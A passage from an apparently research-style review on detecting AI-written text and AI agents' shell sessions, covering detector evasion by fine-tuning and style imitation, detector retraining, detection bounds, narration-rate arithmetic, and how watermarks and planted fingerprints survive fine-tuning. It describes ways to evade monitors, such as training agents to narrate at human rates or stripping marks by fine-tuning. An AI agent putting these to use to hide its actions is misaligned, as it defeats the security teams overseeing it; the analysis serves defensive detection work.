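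Instructions alone evade detectors much less often than fine-tuning does, even with newer models. Epoch AI, a research group, showed three models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then tested the results with the detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, compared with 0% to 1% of pieces that the models wrote from a short, plain request. The detectors did worst on scientific writing, missing 24% to 29% of imitations. On fiction, which is closest to the copyright study, Pangram missed only 1%. The change to the weights, more than the request to imitate someone, seems to have defeated the detectors in the earlier study.

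One plausible reason is that these detectors partly detect the effects of chat training. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram classify most base-model text as human, as Anand and colleagues had also found, but not text from the matching instruction-tuned models. They suggest that the detectors mainly track artefacts of instruction tuning. Training a chat model on a single novelist's books could then work by moving it away from the assistant's style. This would also explain why, in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026), Pangram's detection rate fell from 77% to 24% when a coding agent assembled its answers largely from a base model's text.

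If so, the assistant's prose style is a good sign of a chat model only until someone fine-tunes the model on the right examples.

### Detectors that learn from the attack

Those experiments tested detectors that had not trained on the new kind of text. Companies update their detectors, though, so an attack that works now may fail after the next update. Updates can also improve detection of text from models that nobody has trained to evade detectors. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram on 100 abstracts from GPT-5.4 shortly after that model's release, and Pangram classified 66% of them as fully human. It did much better after an update in May.

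An adversary who can't see the detector has to train against a substitute. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama chat model against a substitute detector, raising the share of its texts that escaped this detector from 1.5% to 98.5%. They then entered a competition where the texts were judged by other teams' detectors, which were unknown to them. Their entries came sixth and seventh, which they interpret as only partial transfer. The model's writing had also become shorter, simpler and less varied, so it had not learned to write like a person in any general sense.

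Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, studied what happens when a detector is retrained to catch an attack. Their attacks used instructions and rewriting, without fine-tuning the model. The method that had won the previous year's competition fooled an ordinary detector with 57% to 99% of texts, depending on the model. After the researchers retrained a detector on such texts, the method fooled it with at most 2.5%, and the disguised texts were easier to detect than the model's normal writing.

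Other attacks still worked after retraining. When Galat and Rizoiu had Claude write in styles that were rare in the detector's training data, about 80% of the texts from the strongest attack got past a retrained detector. They then added similarly styled human writing to the training data, expecting this to fix the weakness, but the strongest attack's success rate rose slightly, to 85%. Attacks that imitated the human texts in the detector's training data failed almost completely.

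A separate group of detectors, trained on different data, let through only 19% of the texts from the attack that best evaded the retrained detector. Other attacks beat this group but failed against the retrained detector. A defender who runs two dissimilar detectors would therefore be much harder to fool, but would get more false alarms if either one can raise an alert. The results for unusual styles come from one model and 20 topics, so the exact percentages could easily change.

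Training a detector on a small amount of disguised text can help it considerably when the disguise is a familiar kind. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), detectors trained only on ordinary text did much worse after another program paraphrased the text they had to judge. Adding paraphrased examples to the training data restored their performance. Adding examples paraphrased twice helped little more.

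*Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a small chat model rewrite ChatGPT's answers to remove assistant habits such as numbered lists and formal transitions, and to make the tone more conversational. The worst-affected detector caught 67.5% of the rewritten answers, down from 99.5% of the originals. The numbered lists probably helped that detector, but they may account for only part of the drop because the rewriting changed several things at once. A lighter rewrite made the answers easier to detect, because the rewriting model added habits of its own.

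### Style that survives the training

A model can fool a detector and still keep its recognisable writing style. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) repeated the kind of training that Nicks and colleagues had used, then added a detector, StyleDetect, which compares a text's style with 100 examples from the model before the adversary trained it. The figures are AUCs, averaged over three models that wrote Reddit comments.

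| The model trained against | FastDetectGPT | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| FastDetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.96 |

Training against FastDetectGPT, which measures how predictable each word is, worked, but training against StyleDetect barely did. StyleDetect's 100 examples don't explain the difference by themselves, because a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning instead of style had an AUC of only about 0.67, with or without the attack. StyleDetect also remained effective with examples from models other than the suspected one, so an investigator might not need to guess the right model in advance.

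Rivera Soto and colleagues think generic training fails because there is no single human style to move towards. They therefore built a stronger attack that rewrites machine text in the style of a particular person. It fooled every detector they tried, including StyleDetect, when the detector saw one comment at a time. When they averaged each detector's scores over several comments, the model that had simply trained against a detector became recognisable after five. The stronger attack went undetected until about 50 on Reddit, whose comments it had learned from, but only until about five on blogs.

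This is probably the most important result of the group for agents, because an agent that evades detection in a single message can still be detected across the many messages of an account, a session or a campaign.

### Code written to look human

Code is closer to what agents produce. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes DroidCollection, a set of over a million code samples from people and 43 models, including machine-written code meant to pass as human. About half of these disguised samples come from models told to write like a person, and the rest from models the researchers fine-tuned to prefer human solutions to machine ones. The table shows how some of the detectors performed.

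| Detector | Human code correctly passed | Disguised code caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 53% | 10% |
| M4 | 40% | 73% |
| M4, retrained on DroidCollection | 91% | 67% |
| DroidDetect (large version) | 98% | 92% |

M4 flagged 60% of human code, which undercuts its apparent large advantage over GPTZero. Both detectors were built mainly for prose. DroidDetect, the researchers' own detector, was trained partly on disguised code. It caught 92% of the disguised samples with a false-positive rate of about 2%. The paper combines samples from fine-tuned models with samples produced using instructions. If each group made up half of the disguised samples, DroidDetect must have caught at least 84% of the code from the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning therefore didn't make the code undetectable to a defender who had examples of it.

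*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, extended the collection to two million samples and 77 models, with less reassuring results. It tested how well detectors could sort code into human, machine, mixed and disguised. The best detector recognised 72.2% of the disguised code as disguised. It labelled another 18.6% as ordinary machine code, which is still good enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model was involved, and 7.3% as human. It also mislabelled 23.3% of the human code. The average F1 across the four categories was 61.65%.

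Detectors did even worse on code in new programming languages or for new purposes. Every detector trained on the benchmark scored below random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, did better, with an F1 of 62.31% on a sample of the data. In a related competition, the system described in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored 0.993 on data like its training set and 0.845 on unseen languages and purposes. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes systems that finished well behind the leaders in all three parts of that competition, one of which included code altered to hide its origin.

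In *AICD Bench*, explanatory phrases and comment markers often led detectors to label unfamiliar human code as machine-written. For example, code that accompanies research papers tends to have long explanatory comments, while solutions to programming puzzles have few, so a detector trained on puzzles could mislabel a careful scientist's code. A narration detector could make the same mistake with an administrator who comments their scripts, so it would need examples of human work from the same setting.

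### A limit on every detector

These results all concern particular detectors, and someone might build a better one. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) studied how well the best possible detector could do. That depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human text, the same measure used in the Shibboleth traps.

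Whatever rule a detector uses, its true-positive rate $t$ can exceed its false-positive rate $f$ by at most this distance:

$$t \le \min(f + \mathrm{TV},\, 1)$$

The AUC is the area under the curve of $t$ against $f$. Adding up the highest value of $t$ that this rule allows, as $f$ goes from 0 to 1, gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(f+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,df = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

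If TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUC above 0.875. If it is 0.1, the limit is 0.595, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 11% of machine texts. An adversary who brings machine text closer to human text therefore makes every detector worse, including those that nobody has invented yet. (A deliberate mark has the opposite effect, because it moves the machine's text away from human text.)

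The theorem doesn't establish how small TV is for real models, or that training can make it small. The overshooting in the experiments by Nicks and colleagues shows that a model can fool a detector while its text remains quite far from human writing.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replies that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has several texts from the same source. The relevant distance is then between collections of $n$ texts. If machine and human texts differ at all, and the texts are independent, this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, and the limit on the AUC rises with it. The paper gives a similar result for texts that depend on one another.

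The theorem and the reply are compatible. The theorem limits what a teacher can detect from one essay, while the reply shows how a website with hundreds of posts from one account can do better. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' experiment, for example, the total variation distance was small enough to defeat detection from one comment but not from 50.

### Fourteen commands or 570

The same reasoning applies to an agent's commands. Nobody has measured how often agents and people narrate their commands, but suppose agents narrate 30% of theirs and people narrate 5%. Each narrated command then multiplies the odds that the commands came from an agent by six (0.30/0.05). Each command without narration lowers those odds slightly, multiplying them by about 0.74 (0.70/0.95).

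The average effect per command, when an agent really is acting, is the *relative entropy* of the two rates. With $p$ as the agent's rate and $q$ as the human rate, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For the invented rates, this gives

$$D(0.30\,\|\,0.05) = 0.30\ln 6 + 0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 0.324$$

Evidence of 100 to 1 corresponds to $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$. Dividing 4.605 by 0.324 gives about 14 commands.

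Now suppose that someone trains the agent to narrate only 8% of its commands:

$$D(0.08\,\|\,0.05) = 0.08\ln 1.6 + 0.92\ln\frac{0.92}{0.95} \approx 0.0081$$

The observer now needs about 570 commands to get equally strong evidence, 40 times as many as before, even though the adversary removed less than three-quarters of the narration. Once the two rates are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of commands needed.

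The next table connects these figures to the bound. The distances come from counting how many commands in a session are narrated, assuming that the commands are independent of each other.

| Agent's narration rate | Commands observed | TV from a person's session | Highest AUC the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 14 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 8% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 8% | 14 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
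| 8% | 570 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The 100 to 1 figure is an average, so individual sessions will give stronger or weaker evidence. At the original rates, an observer who flags any session with at least three narrated commands out of 14 would catch about 84% of agents and wrongly flag about 3% of people. If few visitors are agents, 100 to 1 is too weak. Reaching 10,000 to 1 would take twice as many commands, about 28 at the higher rate and 1,140 at the lower one.

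Under these assumptions, an adversary would hide better by matching the human rate of narration than by removing all narration. If people narrate 5% of their commands, a person would run 90 commands without commenting only about 1% of the time. Complete silence would therefore give 100-to-1 evidence after about 90 commands, much sooner than a rate of 8% would. Similarly, a model that drives a detector's AUC to 0.5 is better hidden than one that drives it to 0.30.

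All of these numbers are less reliable because real commands are not independent. For example, an agent that writes a script with numbered steps will comment several lines in a row. If commands came in blocks of ten, with comments on either every command in a block or none, the observer would need about 5,700 commands instead of 570.

Variation between people is harder to fix. An average of 5% could describe a group in which most people never comment and a few comment on half of what they type. For one of those few, the calculation would wrongly give a higher and higher probability of being an agent as the session went on. The argument about silence fails for the same reason, since it is ordinary for a person never to comment. An observer would need to know how much narration varies between people and, ideally, how the account's owner normally works.

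### From prose to an agent's session

The results on prose probably carry over to the comments and status lines in an agent's commands, since these are also text that fine-tuning can change. They may even be easier to change than prose. Tommasel and Rodriguez's model evaded detection, but its writing became simpler and less varied. A shell script still works when its comments become simpler or disappear, so the requirement that a command must work does little to preserve them.

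The same requirement does protect other tells. Commands are harder to replace than words, because almost any word has a near-synonym, while a different command may break the agent's task. Someone who trains an agent to change its order of work or how it repairs errors has to check that it still succeeds, and each check means running a whole task instead of producing a paragraph. This makes the training slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

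A single command contains much less evidence than the passages in these studies. Epoch AI used pieces of about 500 words. DroidCollection and *AICD Bench* exclude code shorter than six lines, and neither includes shell scripts. We can therefore infer little from their detection rates about a line such as `df -h /`.

But sessions can be long. The JADEPUFFER attacker sent more than 600 payloads. If each counted as one command, they would be just enough for 100-to-1 evidence at the lower narration rate. The agent that attacked Amazon's honeypot took 94 actions, which would give only about 2-to-1 evidence at that rate. An attacker could also spread the work over several addresses or accounts, so the observer would have to link them before adding up the evidence.

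Access to the detector also matters. A student can run an essay through a commercial detector before handing it in, but an attacker usually can't query the monitoring software on a company's network. The attacker would have to train against a substitute, and in the tests on prose, evasion learned that way transferred only partly to other detectors. Keeping the detector secret helps less with an obvious habit like narration, because an attacker can guess that commentary looks suspicious without seeing any scores.

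A security team could train a detector without first catching real intruders, by fine-tuning some agents to work quietly and recording their sessions alongside those of ordinary administrators. DroidDetect was trained in a similar way, on disguised code that its developers made themselves. The benchmarks on code suggest that a detector of disguised agents would recognise disguises similar to those in its training data fairly well, but could do badly on an unfamiliar one or on a network where people work differently.

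## Watermarks and planted fingerprints under fine-tuning

Engineers design watermarks to be recognisable and to last, which makes them a useful comparison for assistant habits. Even if fine-tuning quickly removes a watermark, that is only weak evidence that it would also remove an accidental habit. But the watermark experiments still show a lot about which signals last.

### How a green-list watermark works

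The best-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It changes how the software picks each token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as usual.
2. The software uses the previous token and a key to set up a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list.
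4. The software adds a constant, $\delta$, to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. If $G$ of the $T$ tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In unmarked text, about a fraction $\gamma$ of tokens are green by chance, so $z$ is usually near 0. A rule that flags texts with $z$ above 4 has a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a 200-token text with 140 green tokens has a $z$ of 5.66. A 12-token command reaches only 3.46 even if every token is green, and no text shorter than 16 tokens can reach 4.

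A small loss of signal can greatly increase the amount of text needed to detect a watermark. If 70% of tokens are green, 100 tokens are enough to reach $z = 4$, but if fine-tuning lowers the green share to 55%, detection at the same threshold takes 1,600 tokens. The required length grows with the inverse square of the green share's excess over the 50% expected by chance, much as it did for narrated commands.

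A big advantage of the test over any detector of habits is that its false-positive rate can be calculated from the random lists, without collecting human writing. Repetition can make this calculation wrong, because a repeated pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. That would leave less usable text in a shell session, where an agent may run the same few commands dozens of times.

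Commands also give the software little choice of token. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$. When many tokens are equally likely, the software picks a green one about 88% of the time. But when the model gives a red token a 99% probability and all the alternatives are green, the software still picks the red token about 93% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a `for` loop, whose first few tokens largely determine the rest. With these settings, their detector caught 98.4% of 200-token continuations of news-like text, and most of those it missed allowed little variation.

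Removing the mark from the text takes many edits. Even if an adversary who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way, $z$ is still about 6.3.

### Putting the mark into the weights

An adversary with the model's weights can avoid the mark much more easily, without any fine-tuning. The software that picks tokens adds the mark, which isn't stored in the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet runs that software on its own computers, so customers can't switch it off. Someone who downloads the weights can instead pick tokens with ordinary software, which leaves no mark in the text.

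Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tried to solve this by training Llama 2 7B to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. One version learned to match the copy's probabilities for every next token, and the other learned from 640,000 passages the copy had written. Both versions favoured green tokens under ordinary sampling. When the green list depended only on the previous token, the detector separated their text from human text with an AUC of 1.00. The pattern was harder to learn when the list depended on the previous two tokens, and the AUCs fell to 0.80 and 0.74.

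Further fine-tuning on ordinary web text removed the mark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) measured how quickly this happens. The table shows the share of 200-token texts that the paper's detectors caught at a 5% false-positive rate. GaussMark, a different kind of mark, adds a secret pattern of random noise to some of the weights.

| What happened to the marked model | Green-list mark | GaussMark |
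|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% |
| 500 steps of LoRA on maths problems | 99% | 97% |
| 500 steps of LoRA on web text | 76% | 86% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths problems | 75% | 69% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths problems | 55% | 66% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

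Training on maths weakened the marks less, partly because the researchers tested the models on news-like text. The marks were much weaker when the researchers tested on maths instead. A mark therefore fades fastest in the kind of writing that the new training covers.

Watermarks survive fine-tuning better when the model has trained on them for longer. Gloaguen and colleagues trained one small GPT-2 model to produce the green-list watermark on about 40 million tokens and another on about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths problems, the detector caught 48% of the first model's texts and 81% of the second's, at a 1% false-positive rate. After the same number of steps on web text, it caught 47% and 63%. By analogy, a habit that a developer reinforced throughout post-training might outlast one learned from a few thousand examples, though these experiments didn't measure habits.

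Gu and colleagues also used their method to forge a watermark. They trained Alpaca-7B on watermarked answers from the chat version of Llama 2. The resulting model answered 71% of harmful questions, and these answers tended to contain Llama's watermark. Llama 2 chat itself answered none of the questions. They conclude that a watermark can show that a language model wrote something, but shouldn't be used to blame a particular model. The same is true of writing style, which a model can also learn from another model's output.

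### Newer marks for open models

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the mark in the model's final layer, which produces the token scores. The altered layer blends a fixed set of green lists according to the meaning of the text so far, instead of using a new list for every token. The developer publishes the altered layer, keeps the original secret, and tests a text by comparing its probability under the two versions. Bakshi and colleagues report that this detects at least 99% of marked texts with a 1% false-positive rate, and that the mark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones.

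OpenStamp is still easy to weaken with fine-tuning. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models. Detection rates stayed between 85.6% and 94.8% after the models were compressed or 30% of their weights were deleted, but fell to 28.8% for one model and 11.6% for the other after 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text. These last two rates are lower than the 76% for the older green-list mark after the same number of LoRA steps, but this is weak evidence about which mark is better because the texts here were only 64 tokens long and the detection threshold was different.

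Shekhar and colleagues also worked out when a change to the model weakens a mark. Let $X$ be a token drawn from the marked model, $d(X)$ the amount the mark adds to that token's score, and $r(X)$ the amount fine-tuning adds. For small changes, the average evidence per token changes by approximately

$$\Delta \approx \mathrm{Cov}\big(d(X),\, r(X)\big)$$

When fine-tuning tends to lower the scores that the mark raised, the covariance is negative and the mark weakens. If the two changes are unrelated, the covariance is near zero and the mark mostly survives. This approximation matched the average loss of evidence measured after LoRA. It may also explain why web text is so damaging. Ordinary text doesn't favour green tokens, so training on almost any passage reduces the model's bias toward them.

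Some results are more optimistic. *SAME* (2026) reports that a meaning-based mark, inserted once, persisted through successive rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, *merging* a marked model with its unmarked original, by blending their weights evenly, cut detection of the green-list mark to 50%. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first mark designed to withstand merging.

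### Secret questions and set answers

A *planted fingerprint* identifies a model instead of a text. The owner trains the model to give set answers to secret questions, then asks those questions to a service that may be using a stolen copy.

In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) use ten questions and 256 possible answers, such as "Without a doubt". They put each question, along with the full lists of questions and answers, through a hash function, which turns its input into an unpredictable but repeatable number. That number selects the question's answer. This prevents an owner from questioning a model and then claiming that whatever it answered was the fingerprint. Two correct answers out of ten count as proof of ownership. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the selected answer to each question,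 it would pass this test about 4 or 5 times in 100,000.

They then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models on complete datasets, with three passes through each. The next table shows how many attempts the owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two different correct answers. The ranges cover eight system-prompt settings, including one that told the model to talk like a pirate. A fingerprint that took more than 1,000 attempts would count as lost.

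| Model and further training | Questions made of random tokens | Questions in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 3 8B, general instructions | 1 to 2 | 1 to 270 |
| Base Llama 3 8B, general instructions and then medical conversations | 2 to 6 | 3 to 35 |
| Chat version of Llama 3 8B, medical conversations | 1 to 25 | 1 to 2 |

Russinovich and colleagues say that random questions survive fine-tuning better, but their own figures for the chat version suggest the opposite. The fingerprint survived in every setting.

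By contrast, *KinGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival fingerprint, found that two passes of LoRA training on general instruction data erased Chain & Hash entirely. The tests may have used slightly different versions of Chain & Hash. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which also re-tested the method, had to reconstruct the list of answers because the published code didn't include the full list. Until someone explains the difference in results, Russinovich and colleagues' survival rates are best read as what their own version can achieve.

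### A mark that only appears in French

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas by training a model to use a green-list mark only when it answers questions in French. To check a suspicious service, the owner asks it 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers into one text and calculates a single $z$.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on each of three datasets, two general and one of maths problems, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They checked each of the 18 fine-tuned models for the fingerprint five times and found it every time. Two older methods that rely on memorised questions and answers each passed all five checks on only one of the 18.

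The mark also survived fine-tuning on French conversations, which should have been the most damaging kind. The mark in each French answer got weaker, which is consistent with the earlier finding that marks fade quickly in the kind of text a model is trained on. The owner could still detect it because 1,000 answers of up to 200 tokens make a text of up to 200,000 tokens. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, a green share of only 50.45% would bring a text of 200,000 tokens to $z = 4$.

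The usefulness of a faded mark therefore depends largely on how much text someone can collect. The owner of a model can buy 1,000 answers for about 20 cents, but a person investigating an intrusion has only what the intruder left behind.

### A watermark made of actions

Even a long agent session may contain little text that can hold a token watermark. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's log records tool calls and results, and that most of the original tokens are lost when software converts the model's output into these records. *AgentMark* (2026) makes a similar argument. Both methods instead put the watermark in the agent's choice of action.

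*TRACE* imagines a company that resells a developer's agent under its own name, and that can edit the logs before anyone inspects them. The developer wants to prove which agent produced them. Suppose the agent can take several actions next and gives action $b$ a probability of $P_b$. A secret key and the record of the previous step produce a number $r_b$ between 0 and 1 for each action. The agent takes the action with the largest value of

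$$r_b^{1/P_b}$$

Over many possible keys, this rule selects each action exactly as often as the unmarked agent would, so the mark shouldn't make the agent perform worse. On a set of simulated household tasks, the marked agent succeeded 83.6% of the time and the unmarked one 82.4%. An adapted green-list mark, which pushes the agent towards certain actions, lowered the rate to 74.3%.

Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and see that the chosen actions have higher ones than chance would produce. *TRACE* gives each choice a score of $-\ln(1-r_b)$, which averages 1 in an unmarked log. When the agent chooses between two equally likely actions, the marked average is 1.5. When only one action makes sense, the average is still 1, so that step provides no evidence. If every decision were an even choice between two actions, the expected $z$ would reach 4 after about 64 decisions.

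Because a reseller could change the recorded actions, *TRACE* adds a second mark. The key and each decision's position determine whether one or two result records follow that decision. A second record is redundant and involves no extra tool call. Gao and colleagues counted a $z$ above 2 as a detection and tried several ways of editing the logs.

| Edit to the log | $z$ for choice of action | $z$ for number of records |
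|---|---|---|
| None | 11.34 | 14.34 |
| Delete 70% of result records at random | 4.06 | Below 2 |
| Have a language model replace the recorded actions with other plausible ones | −3.51 | 14.34 |
| Delete 70% of result records and replace at least 60% of actions | Below 2 | Below 2 |

Gao and colleagues argue, after deleting records at random, that anyone who removes both marks has to ruin the log. That may be too optimistic, because a reseller who recognised the redundant records could delete only those and lose nothing a customer needs. To catch the edit, the developer would then have to compare the log with its own records of what the agent did.

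*TRACE* also needs a lot of cooperation. The developer has to control how the agent picks its actions, whoever runs the environment has to list the actions available at each step, and the log format has to allow the extra records. The method also uses the agent's probability for each action, but *TrajMark* (2026), which marks coding agents, notes that the tool interfaces it tested report only the chosen call. An intruder who runs a downloaded model in a custom harness would meet none of these requirements. *TRACE* doesn't test fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would hardly matter, since the mark comes from the software around the model and disappears when someone stops using that software.

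A mark on actions can also incriminate the wrong party. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who collects enough logs could learn which actions the mark makes more likely in each situation, then forge a damaging log and have it attributed to the agent's owner.

### Would an accidental habit fade faster?

The reason to think so is that researchers chose the form of these marks and tried to make them durable, yet still lost most of the signal after a few hundred steps of training on web text. No one has tried to make numbered steps or chatty comments durable.

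Designers want a mark to be durable, but they keep it faint because it also has to be invisible to readers and leave the quality of the text intact. An assistant habit doesn't have to be faint. If an agent narrates a third of its commands and people almost never narrate theirs, the habit could lose most of its strength and still be noticeable.

The two signals also respond to different training examples. The covariance formula works for any feature that can be scored, including comments, if $d$ is replaced by that feature's score. Fine-tuning weakens a feature only when the training examples push against it. If a developer trains a watermarked model on thousands of carefully commented shell scripts written by people, the watermark should fade because the scripts don't favour green tokens, but the model should keep writing comments. The watermark would therefore disappear first. Scripts without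 comments would probably weaken both.

A watermark also relies on a single signal chosen in advance, so if fine-tuning removes the preference for green tokens, the person with the key has nothing else to look for. An agent that stops writing comments after fine-tuning may still print status lines or number its files, and an observer can retrain a detector on whatever habits remain.

Some work on fingerprints supports the idea that a signal lasts longer when it is spread out. *KinGuard* trains its fingerprint into a model as a body of knowledge, and found that this survived fine-tuning better than fingerprints made of memorised questions and answers. The fingerprint in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), which is spread across a pattern of meaning in the model's answers, kept nearly all its coded information after further training on three instruction datasets. Both papers tested their own methods,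 though, and because both fingerprints were planted deliberately, the results don't show that assistant habits are spread out in the same way.

Habits are easier than watermarks to remove on purpose, though. An adversary can see whether the comments are gone, but may not be able to check for a watermark without its secret key.

The failure of designed marks is therefore poor evidence about how long habits last. Habits may well outlast watermarks when someone fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose, but they may disappear sooner than watermarks when someone sets out to remove them. Nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers could do so by adding a green-list mark to the fine-tuning test on verbose and terse agent runs suggested earlier, and measuring it alongside the comments.
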